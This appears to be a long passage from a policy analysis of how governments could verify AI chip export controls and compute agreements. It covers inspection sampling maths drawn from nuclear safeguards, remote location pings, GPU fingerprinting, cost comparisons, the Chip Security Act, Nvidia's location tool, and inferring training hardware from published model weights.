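Cryptographers faced a similar problem when they designed protocols for parties who distrust each other to compute something together. They usually assumed that participants would either follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, or cheat in any way they could. Protection against the first kind of participant takes little computation but is weak, and protection against the second takes a lot. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, 2007) introduced a case in between, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught.

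A protocol for this case has a deterrence factor, ε, the minimum probability that the honest participants detect an attempt to cheat. In one type, the first participant prepares ten encrypted copies of a computation. The second opens and checks nine of them, chosen at random, and uses the tenth. If the first participant has corrupted one copy, the cheating goes undetected only if that copy is the unopened one, so ε is 90%. The designers can choose ε with Becker's rule. If undetected cheating would bring $30 million and discovery would cost $120 million, any ε above 20% is enough to deter it.

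An inspector can apply the same idea to a data center's records. The operator first commits to a complete record, for example by sending the inspector a digital fingerprint of every file, and only then learns which files it must show. If the inspector checks a random tenth of the files, an operator with one false file has a 10% chance of being caught, but an operator who needs ten false files has a 65% chance. Large or long-running violations are therefore easier to deter than small ones.

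This reasoning holds only if a failed check proves guilt. Aumann and Lindell took care that a participant whose computer had crashed would not be accused of cheating. It is harder to tell cheating from accidents in a data center, where seals break, clocks drift and chips fail for innocent reasons.

### False alarms and convenient faults

Punishing honest owners by mistake is unfair, and it also makes honesty less attractive. If an honest owner has a chance *a* of a wrongful fine, the chance of punishing a cheat has to exceed

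(*m* + *ak*) / (*m* + *k*)

If an honest site has a 5% chance each year of being wrongly fined twice the value of its chips, the required detection rates rise from 20% and 33% to 24% and 37%. An honest site with $60 million of chips would also lose an average of $6 million a year in fines. No operator would accept this, so the government has to investigate each alarm before it punishes anyone.

Investigations can be worth their cost even when most alarms are false. In the earlier example of a test run on a million chips, 950 alarms were real and 9,990 were false. If each follow-up costs $500 (another invented figure), investigating them all costs about $5.5 million, or $5,800 for every diverted chip found. At $20 million of damage per site, each diverted chip does $10,000 of damage, so the follow-ups pay for themselves if they prevent that damage. Cutting the test's false-alarm rate from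 1% to 0.1% would still lower the cost to about $1,000 per chip found.

A second test that fails for different reasons can have a similar effect. If it is as accurate as the first and the government investigates only chips that both tests flag, about 900 alarms are real and 100 are false, but nearly 50 more diverted chips escape detection. Two tests that react to the same network congestion would help much less, because they would often be wrong about the same chips.

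False alarms also affect whether inspections take place. In the model from Agarwal and colleagues, each false accusation costs the inspector. If false accusations add an average of $100,000 to the cost of visiting an honest site, the equilibrium diversion rate in the earlier game rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

Owners can also hide cheating among accidental faults. Suppose 1% of tamper-evident seals break by accident each year, so a site with 2,000 chips normally has about 20 broken seals. The government could agree with owners to investigate any site with more than 30. In an average year, six or seven of the 500 honest sites would exceed that limit by chance. Secretly opening 20 chips would put a site over the limit about 99% of the time, but opening five would do so only about 11% of the time.

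If every owner opened five chips, the fleet would have about 12,500 broken seals instead of 10,000. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large increase, so the government would know that owners were cheating but not which ones. That knowledge would do little to deter cheating, since each owner could blame its broken seals on accidents.

More reliable seals would help most, because fewer would break by accident and cheaters would find it harder to use accidents as an excuse. The government could also send a random sample of broken seals to a laboratory, or require owners to report each break within a day and let an inspector replace the seal. It could charge a modest fee for every unexplained break without proving intent. At $500 per seal, an honest site with $60 million of chips would pay only about $10,000 a year. But the fee would barely deter a smuggler who earns $15,000 from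 each chip, so it could supplement the larger penalties but not replace them.

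## How many chips and sites to inspect

Once a government has decided how likely detection should be, it has to turn that probability into a number of inspections. Suppose inspectors check *n* chips chosen at random from a fleet of *N*. Each chip has a chance *n*/*N* of being in the sample. If *d* chips are missing, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. Setting this equal to β, the largest acceptable chance of missing the diversion, gives

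*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same formula to decide how many containers of nuclear material to measure. The formula is an approximation, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, but the error is usually small. If five of 500 items are missing, the formula gives 226 checks for a 95% chance of detection, while the exact answer is 225.

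The table applies the formula to the invented fleet of a million chips.

| Missing chips | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 900,000 | 950,000 |
| 100 | 6,900 | 22,800 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 690 | 2,300 | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 230 | 300 |

Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 95% takes a little over four times as many checks. Looking for 100 missing chips instead of 10,000 takes about a hundred times as many. The most important choice is therefore the smallest diversion that inspectors need to find. For a 95% chance of detection, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing share of the fleet. If 1% of the chips are missing, about 300 checks are enough, whether the fleet has one million chips or ten million.

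### How nuclear inspectors choose

The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing.

The significant quantity determines *d*. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A thief would need four of them to get a significant quantity, so *d* is 4, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of detecting the theft would have to measure 438 containers. The IAEA commonly sets the detection probability at 20%, 50% or 90%, and at 20% they would need to measure only 55.

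Inspectors also need to find the loss before the material can be used in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent reactor fuel. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets a standard detection goal of one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials once irradiated, and one year for less dangerous material such as low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is too long for plutonium metal, so it looks like a compromise between the danger and the cost of inspections.

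### A significant quantity of chips

Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI chips. Baker and colleagues limit their study of treaty verification to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design for checks between rival states, Cankaya asks readers what scale of secret computing would matter.

Legal limits on training are one possible starting point. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists several, including those in the table. The table assumes a year-long training run on the chips from the earlier example, which perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% utilization.

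| Training limit, in operations | Source | Chips needed | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | A treaty that researchers proposed in 2025 | 80 | 36,800 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act | 800 | 3,740 |
| 10²⁶ | A California law, SB 53 | 8,000 | 375 |

The proposed treaty would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If 16 missing chips were the significant quantity, inspectors would have to check about 171,000 chips, or a sixth of the fleet.

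A cheat could use more chips for less time. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes 145 days with 2,000 chips, or 29 days with 10,000. Inspectors have less time to find the larger diversion but need fewer checks to do it, about 300 every 29 days compared with about 1,500 every 145 days for the smaller one. Both come to about 3,800 checks a year, so the annual number depends almost entirely on the limit on training.

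Export controls need a different standard because they aim to preserve a national lead. By the earlier formula, diverting 10,000 chips shortens the US lead by about seven and a half hours, and diverting 100 shortens it by less than five minutes. A government that cares only about the average lead could ignore a diversion of 100 chips. A government that fears a weapons laboratory will get them should probably look for that buyer through tips and intelligence, because random checks are a very expensive way to find so few chips.

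### Shavit's plan for catching training runs

The best-known sampling plan for AI chips comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. The plan is meant to catch an owner who keeps its chips but trains a forbidden model on them. At random moments, each chip's firmware would save a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, and the owner would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and ask the owner to match each fingerprint to a declared run. One chip with a fingerprint from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

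Let *k* be the number of chips the run needs, *T* its length in days, *M* the number of days in each inspection period and *f* the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day. For a detection probability *p*, inspectors have to check this many chips per period:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln[1 − (*k*/*N*)(1 − *e*^(−*fM*))] × *M*/*T*

The term 1 − *e*^(−*fM*) is the chance that a chip has saved at least one fingerprint during the period. With one fingerprint every ten days and a 30-day period, this chance is 95%. The factor *M*/*T* accounts for inspectors having several chances to catch a long run.

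Shavit calculates that to have a 90% chance of detection at an owner with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to check about 24,300 chips a year to catch runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They would need to check 771 to catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations and 60 for runs of about 10²⁶. The 90% chance applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because fingerprints from before a run crosses the limit are not evidence of a violation.

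Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit also considers treating all the world's chips as one fleet. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

This estimate has held up fairly well. Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, which equals 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But the number of checks grows in proportion to the world's computing power, so governments would have to keep hiring inspectors unless they raised the limit. A thousand chips per inspector also seems optimistic if the chips are scattered around the world, though Shavit suggests bringing them to a central site.

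Later work has raised more doubts about the fingerprints than about the arithmetic. Shavit admitted that many chips already sold might lack the necessary security features, and that nobody had a simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still counted on-chip logging among the methods with unsolved technical problems.

Newer proposals put the monitoring equipment outside the chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that within a day, a power meter can usually detect training hidden among ordinary use of AI models. The best evasion method escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. Cankaya proposes recording the data traffic between servers and having the owner produce randomly chosen parts of it for checking in a secure facility.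 Under either approach, inspectors would examine meters and cables instead of a large sample of chips, which should be far less work.

Rahman warns that developers can spread a training run over many small sites. Sampling by chip still works, because every chip on the register is equally likely to be chosen wherever it is. It cannot find unregistered chips, so Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and rewards for whistleblowers. Inspectors also have to travel more for each chip they check when sites are small.

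### Why visits matter more than checks

Detecting that 10,000 chips are missing takes only 300 checks, but in the invented fleet a random sample of 300 chips would be spread over about 225 of the 500 sites. If smugglers have emptied five sites, applying the formula to sites instead of chips shows that inspectors also have to visit about 225 for a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the five.

The number of visits depends heavily on how the missing chips are spread.

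| Where the 10,000 missing chips came from | Visits for a 95% chance | Chips to check per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sites, all chips gone | 225 | 1 |
| 10 sites, half the chips gone | 134 | 5 |
| 100 sites, 5% of the chips gone | 15 | 60 |
| All 500 sites, 1% of the chips gone | 1 | 280 |

Smugglers who empty whole sites are the hardest to find by random visits but the easiest to find by checking electricity use, since an empty data center uses hardly any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "power accounting", which compares a site's actual power use with what its declared chips should need. If this comparison reliably exposes any site that has lost more than a quarter of its chips, smugglers who want 10,000 chips must take them from at least 20 sites, and inspectors need only about 74 visits, checking ten chips at each. An owner could keep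 power use up by running older chips in place of the missing ones, but would have to buy them and pay for the electricity.

Shorter deadlines add to the cost. If one round of inspections takes 225 visits, the government needs 900 visits a year to get the same assurance every quarter instead of once a year, and 2,700 to get it every month. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

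A government that only wants to deter owners needs fewer visits. In the earlier example, 100 visits a year were just enough to make diversion unprofitable for a single owner. That many visits would have a 67% chance of reaching at least one of five emptied sites. The 95% standard makes more sense when the owner is a state that nobody can fine.

### Choosing sites by risk

Selecting sites at random makes no use of what the government already knows. Suppose shipping records and location checks point to 100 suspicious sites, and four of the five emptied sites are among them. Then 53 random visits within that group give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the government has misjudged the risks and all five are elsewhere, those 53 visits find nothing. Adding 47 random visits among the other 400 sites would give a 46% chance of detection in that case. The random visits also make it harder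 for smugglers to avoid inspection by learning what inspectors consider suspicious.

Inspectors must also decide how thoroughly to check each site. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyzes how an inspector should divide limited resources between two parties. The inspector should spread effort over both if each additional unit of effort raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, but should pick one party at random and concentrate on it if each unit raises the chance by more.

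Inspectors learn nothing from traveling to a data center and passing through security, so a site is worth visiting only if they can do useful work there. Once they are inside, checking the sixtieth chip adds less information than checking the sixth. It therefore makes sense to visit a random selection of sites and check a moderate number of chips at each, instead of trying to reach every site with too few staff.

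### Missed, swapped and borrowed chips

The figures so far assume that inspectors recognize every diversion they come across. If they recognize only a share *w*, the number of checks or visits needed is the original number divided by *w*. At 80%, the 300 checks become 375 and the 225 visits become about 280. At 40%, the formula gives more than 560 visits, but there are only 500 sites. Visiting every site once would give a 92% chance of detection, so the government would have to repeat some visits or improve its inspections to reach its target.

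*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the earlier formula for repeated checks to imperfect audits. If auditors check *m* of *n* items in each round and recognize a problem with probability *w*, the chance of finding a particular problem in one round is *wm*/*n*. With 100 visits a year to the 500 sites and 80% recognition, a particular emptied site has a 16% chance of discovery in one year and 41% within three. This assumes that each visit has an independent chance of success. But a dummy server that fools one inspector will probably fool the next one who uses the same method, so changing the method may help more than returning to the site.

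The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion includes dummy items and material borrowed from another facility during an inspection. To catch borrowing, the agency can inspect two facilities at the same time or shortly after one another. Borrowing should be harder with chips, because each chip has its own identity. Inspectors can choose serial numbers after they arrive and demand attestation from those chips. A borrowed chip could not provide a missing chip's attestation unless the owner had extracted the missing chip's key.

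The owner could also bring the missing chips back for the day. This is easy if they are across town and the owner has a week's notice, but nearly impossible if they are in another country and the inspectors have already arrived. If sampled chips are moved to a central site, as Shavit suggests, inspectors would first have to seal the servers so that the owner couldn't substitute other chips before pickup.

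### When to visit

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week for others, but it can make some routine inspections without warning. At fuel fabrication plants it also uses "mailbox" declarations, in which the operator submits its data in near real time, before it knows when inspectors will come. A data center could similarly report the serial numbers of the chips in each rack every day, so that the owner could not rewrite the records after hearing about a visit.

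The Chip Security Act may not require such surprise inspections. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable security mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who knows the date can move evidence beforehand. The wording does not seem to rule out random visits, so the Commerce Department could presumably require them.

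Random dates do not fully solve the problem if the owner can count the visits. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use over a fixed series of periods. If the inspector uses them all early, the owner is free to cheat for the rest of the series. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the model to owners who may cheat several times for different rewards. The game ends if an inspection takes place in the same period as a violation.

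Let *b* be the penalty as a multiple of the reward for cheating. With *r* periods and *m* visits left, the inspector should visit in the next period with probability

*s*(*r* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*r*, *m*)

where *s*(*r*, *m*) = *b*ᵐ + *r* × *b*^(*m*−1) + … + (*r* choose *m*). If *b* is zero, the probability is simply *m*/*r*. With three visits to make in a year, the inspector would visit in January with a 25% chance. If the fine is four times the smuggling premium, as in the earlier inspection game, the chance falls to 15.5%, so the inspector can save more visits for later.

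This schedule does not depend on whether the owner has already cheated undetected, which is very useful because the inspector usually won't know. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward, which is roughly true of a fine based on the value of the chips.

If the inspector commits to the schedule, the owner obeys the rules while visits remain and cheats once they run out. The table shows how often the visits run out before December when the fine is four times the premium. It also shows the owner's average gain from one violation worth $30 million.

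| Visits per year | Chance that they run out early | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | $20.6 million |
| 3 | 22% | $6.7 million |
| 6 | 0.8% | $0.2 million |

The inspector could avoid this weakness by not fixing the number of visits. Von Stengel suggests, as an extension of the model, that a treaty could set an overall inspection frequency and use a public randomizing device. If each site had a slightly more than 20% chance of inspection every month, regardless of earlier visits, the owner would never have a safe month. Each site would average about 2.4 visits a year, fewer than under the three-visit plan.

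For all 500 sites, this would mean about 1,200 visits a year, twelve times as many as in the earlier deterrence example. The extra visits are worth considering only for violations that an owner can finish and hide within a month, such as a short training run or a loan of chips to another company. If chips have been permanently removed, inspectors will still find them missing on a later visit.

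## Remote location checks and physical inspections compared by cost

The main attraction of ping-based location verification is that a landmark server can test a chip's location every hour at almost no cost, while an inspector may reach the same site once a year. Once the chip maker has recorded each chip's public key and the exporter has registered its licensed site, nearby landmark servers can time the chip's signed replies. Congestion can only delay a reply, so the checker repeats the test and keeps the shortest time. Each millisecond of round-trip time in optical fiber adds 100 kilometers to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server.

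The precision of a remote location check depends on having landmarks nearby. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed signals between rented GPUs and public internet-measurement servers. With 30 servers, the tightest circle around a GPU supposedly in Sofia had a radius of 3,168 kilometers, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik. For a B200, they used 168 probes, the nearest of which measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds. That test placed the chip within 44 kilometers of its stated data center and ruled out all 11 false locations. They discarded one more probe because its registered location was wrong, which made its measured time impossibly short. A government should therefore confirm where its landmarks are before relying on them.

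Remote location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not show which side of the Chinese border a nearby data center is on.

### Chips that do not answer

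A chip can answer a ping only if it is switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald therefore warn that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. This gap is serious because smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes shell companies that legally import chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

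Manufacturers have sometimes had employees follow sealed crates to the buyer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and says it is hard to account for millions of chips at every stage. Requiring each chip to answer its first location ping by a deadline would be much cheaper. If the deadline were 60 days after delivery, a front company ordering 2,000 chips a month could collect two or three shipments before the first alarm. The alarm would not bring those chips back, but the maker could refuse to ship more.

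A missed location check is harder to interpret once chips are in use. If 1% of the hypothetical fleet is switched off for repair or storage at any time, 10,000 chips will fail to respond for legitimate reasons. Owners would have to declare which chips are switched off, and inspectors would have to check some of the declarations.

Remote users stay invisible even when a chip answers promptly, so a government also needs the cloud company's customer records.

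### Recognizing a chip without its key

The method depends on the secret key, which an owner with a laboratory may be able to extract. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognizing each chip by small manufacturing differences instead.

In the test, the processing units inside a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies slightly from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. A starting number, called a seed, determines which parts of the chip are used and how long each waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The maker would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and a checker would then use a new one of those seeds each time.

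Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the test 480 times. A single new fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two fingerprints did so every time. These are good results for a first attempt, but if 1.2% of readings failed across a million chips, every round of checks would raise 12,000 false alarms. Nobody knows yet whether the fingerprints survive years of use, shipping or changes in temperature.

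Recording the fingerprints would cost less than 30 cents per chip. Monthly checks over four years need 48 seeds, and at eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, recording takes about 19 minutes. The cost estimate spreads the chip's $30,000 price evenly over the four years.

The length of each run is a bigger problem than the cost. An owner who made the test run 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would save 29 milliseconds. Each millisecond saved allows for another 100 kilometers of distance, so the owner could move the chip 2,900 kilometers farther away, more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong, without changing the total reply time. Tee and Happel recognize this danger and say establishing security would probably take several rounds of attack testing.

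Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a chip by a different trait, the time each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours of full load, and it distinguished two chips with 100% accuracy. But the chips were different models, so the test does not show that the method can tell one H200 from another. They also argue that the fingerprint would expose a relay, in which a nearby machine answers for a chip that has moved. That claim seems too strong, because their probes timed the host computer's network connection, not the fingerprint. A relay could answer the timing test immediately and fetch the fingerprint from the distant chip afterwards.

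### CSET's comparison of five methods

In October 2026, CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of ways to check a chip's location. It covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, including GPS and pings. The researchers considered a method acceptable only if it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria.

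The other methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. An owner could stage a video inspection or, as Avellar and Grunewald note, generate the pictures with AI. GPS signals are too weak to pass through a data center's walls and are easy to fake.

A companion article, *Tracking AI Chips: What Does It Cost?*, compares the two methods that passed, pings and physical inspections. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating a method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find in each. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings in these scenarios. CSET still recommends adding a small number of inspections to a ping system.

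Chips found per dollar is a narrow measure. It leaves out the smuggling that a check deters, which Feldgoise considers impossible to quantify. It also counts a suspicious ping and an inspector's report equally, although the report is much more useful to a prosecutor. However many scenarios a simulation runs, it can support its conclusion only within the range of prices and detection rates that its designers chose.

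### When a visit is the better buy

A simple formula shows which assumptions matter. Let *P* be the annual cost of the ping system and *h* the share of diverted chips it finds. Let *V* be the price of one visit, *S* the number of sites and *w* the share of diversions that inspectors recognize. If *D* chips are missing, pings find *hD* of them for *P* dollars, while a visit to a random site finds an average of *wD*/*S* for *V* dollars. Pings therefore find more chips per dollar when

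*h* / *w* > *P* / (*VS*)

The number of missing chips cancels out, so the comparison doesn't require an estimate of how much smuggling there is. It depends on the cost of the ping system relative to *VS*, the cost of visiting every site once.

For the invented fleet, landmarks and firmware cost about $5.25 million a year. The price of a visit is much less certain. Aarne and Grunewald's estimates for accredited auditors come to about $3,000 per inspection. Dividing the $122 million that BIS spends on enforcement by its roughly 1,500 checks a year gives about $80,000, which is too high because the money also pays for investigations. The table also includes the $200,000 from the inspection game and assumes that inspectors recognize every diversion.

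| Price of one visit | Cost of visiting all 500 sites | Share of diverted chips that pings must find to win |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $1.5 million | Cannot win |
| $20,000 | $10 million | 53% |
| $80,000 | $40 million | 13% |
| $200,000 | $100 million | 5% |

If auditors charged $3,000, visits would be better value than pings for this fleet, even if pings found every diverted chip. If CSET's model works in a similar way, inspections probably came out as worse value every time because a full round of visits always cost much more than the landmarks. Such a high cost is realistic for officials who fly in from another country, but less so for a local auditor.

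Spreading the same million chips over 5,000 smaller sites would raise the cost of a full round of inspections to $15 million at $3,000 per visit. Pings would then be more cost-effective if they found more than 35% of the diverted chips. False alarms make pings more expensive, though. Following up nearly 11,000 alarms at $500 each, as in the earlier example, would roughly double the cost of the ping system and therefore the share of diverted chips it has to find.

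The formula compares averages, so it may not show the best use of the next dollar. Suppose pings find 8,000 of 10,000 diverted chips, and smugglers have copied the keys of the other 2,000. More landmarks would not help, because the smugglers can use the copied keys to answer pings from the right place. If a visit costs $80,000 and a random visit finds an average of four of these chips, the cost is $20,000 per chip. If tips or electricity records narrowed the search to 50 sites, the cost would fall to $2,000 per chip. If each diverted chip does $10,000 of damage, as in the earlier example, the chips found would justify the cost of targeted visits. Random visits would be worth their cost only if they also deterred enough diversion by other owners.

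### Prices beside real budgets

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. An earlier IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the cost of setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years at under $1 million. If "several years" means four, the newer estimate is at least ten times higher. The cost may depend on whether the operator can use existing infrastructure. Transformer notes that a demonstration on H100s ran on Google Cloud servers.

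Even 500 landmarks would cost $12.5 million a year, about a tenth of the $122 million BIS enforcement budget. For fiscal year 2027, the administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the whole bureau, including $301 million for enforcement. The $179 million increase in enforcement funding would pay for about 2,200 visits at $80,000 each. Visiting all 500 sites every month would take 6,000 visits and cost $480 million, more than the request for the whole bureau.

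The shortage of people is at least as serious. If BIS's 11 overseas officers did all of its roughly 1,500 annual checks themselves, each would have to complete one about every two working days. Visiting each site in the hypothetical fleet once a year would use up a third of those checks, and BIS also has to watch for diverted aircraft parts, sensors and many other goods.

If chip makers paid for the landmark servers, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, the servers would not use money that could fund inspectors. BIS would still have to investigate the alarms, and its investigators already have more leads than they can handle. At one working day per alarm, the 11,000 alarms in the earlier example would occupy about 50 investigators for a year. If a government required pings without hiring people to investigate the alarms, much of the pings' value would be wasted.

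### Objections from industry and other critics

The Semiconductor Industry Association and the technology lobby TechNet asked Congress in July 2025 to reconsider the Chip Security Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of feasibility and standards first, and warned that the rules could cost too much without achieving their goals. The IAPS estimates address the cost of the servers well, but they are weaker on whether the system would work against an owner determined to evade it. Congress would learn more from a trial that paid specialists to defeat the system than from another cost estimate.

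Critics also consider the bill's 180-day deadline unrealistic, since major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. That may be achievable for recent chips whose owners cooperate, but it would take longer for older chips or chips whose owners are reluctant.

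Nvidia has mainly worried that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to the United States. After Congress took up the bill, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's products, and the company answered that they contain no kill switches or back doors. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, that it could not reveal what models the chip is training, and that companies like Nvidia already collect more invasive data about their customers. This is a fair reply about privacy, but customers may still fear that Washington will demand more later.

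Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because interpreting chips' locations would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. Supporters of the bill want something more modest. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS cannot reliably tell where chips end up after export. A system that missed half of the diverted chips would still help the agency's few investigators decide where to start.

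### The rules as of December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and the Senate's annual defense authorization bill later included a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). The act now probably has its best chance of becoming law as part of that bill.

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* explains that the act would let companies choose between physical checks and software. The Commerce Department could also require additional mechanisms. A company with a few large customers could send auditors, while Nvidia could rely on software. But companies would also have an incentive to pick whichever method is cheapest. CSET recommends that BIS accept only methods that meet all four criteria, which would limit that incentive.

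The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule requires licenses for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Licensing lets the government demand location checks before the chips leave. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, expects smugglers to move to countries the rule does not cover, such as Nepal or Bhutan. He would like the government to have at least some information on every purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, wherever the buyer is.

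The same rule also caps the renting of chips to Chinese companies, which makes location a smaller part of the problem. McGuire thinks the rule applies to the past too, so an owner that gave at least half of its computing power to Chinese companies was already breaking the law, even though it could have passed every location check.

Nvidia has moved faster than Congress on location checks. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") must use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool is free, so the direct cost to customers is mostly the work of installing and maintaining it. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Based on Epoch AI's estimate,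 that is only about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

Fleet Intelligence is open-source software that runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Nvidia has to rely more on software that the owner controls.

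Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery, which would bring the arrangement close to the mix CSET recommends. But it has not announced when the requirement starts, how it will check locations during audits or what happens to a customer that refuses. The requirement also targets cloud companies, and a shell company that relabels chips and ships them on may never install the software. Refusing further sales to any buyer whose chips do not report would probably do more against such companies than the software.

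### What published models reveal about chips

A method from November 2026 needs no access to the chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, looked for traces of hardware in the weights (the learned numbers) that Chinese AI developers had published.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking starting values. It generates them from a seed and divides the work among the processing units of a GPU, so the number of units determines where each value lands. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example, with workers standing for the units, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Training changes most of the values, but some survive, including those for symbols that never appeared in the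 training data. Anyone who finds the seed and the pattern can work out how many units the chip had.

B200 and B300 chips have 148 of these units, GB200 and GB300 chips have 152, and Hopper chips have 132. DePue found Blackwell patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The strongest match is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for which a physical B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights. Changing the seed by one eliminated the match. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*.

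An AMD chip with about half its units switched off can produce the same arrangement. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that DePue's group ruled out this explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The evidence that these companies had access to restricted chips is therefore strong.

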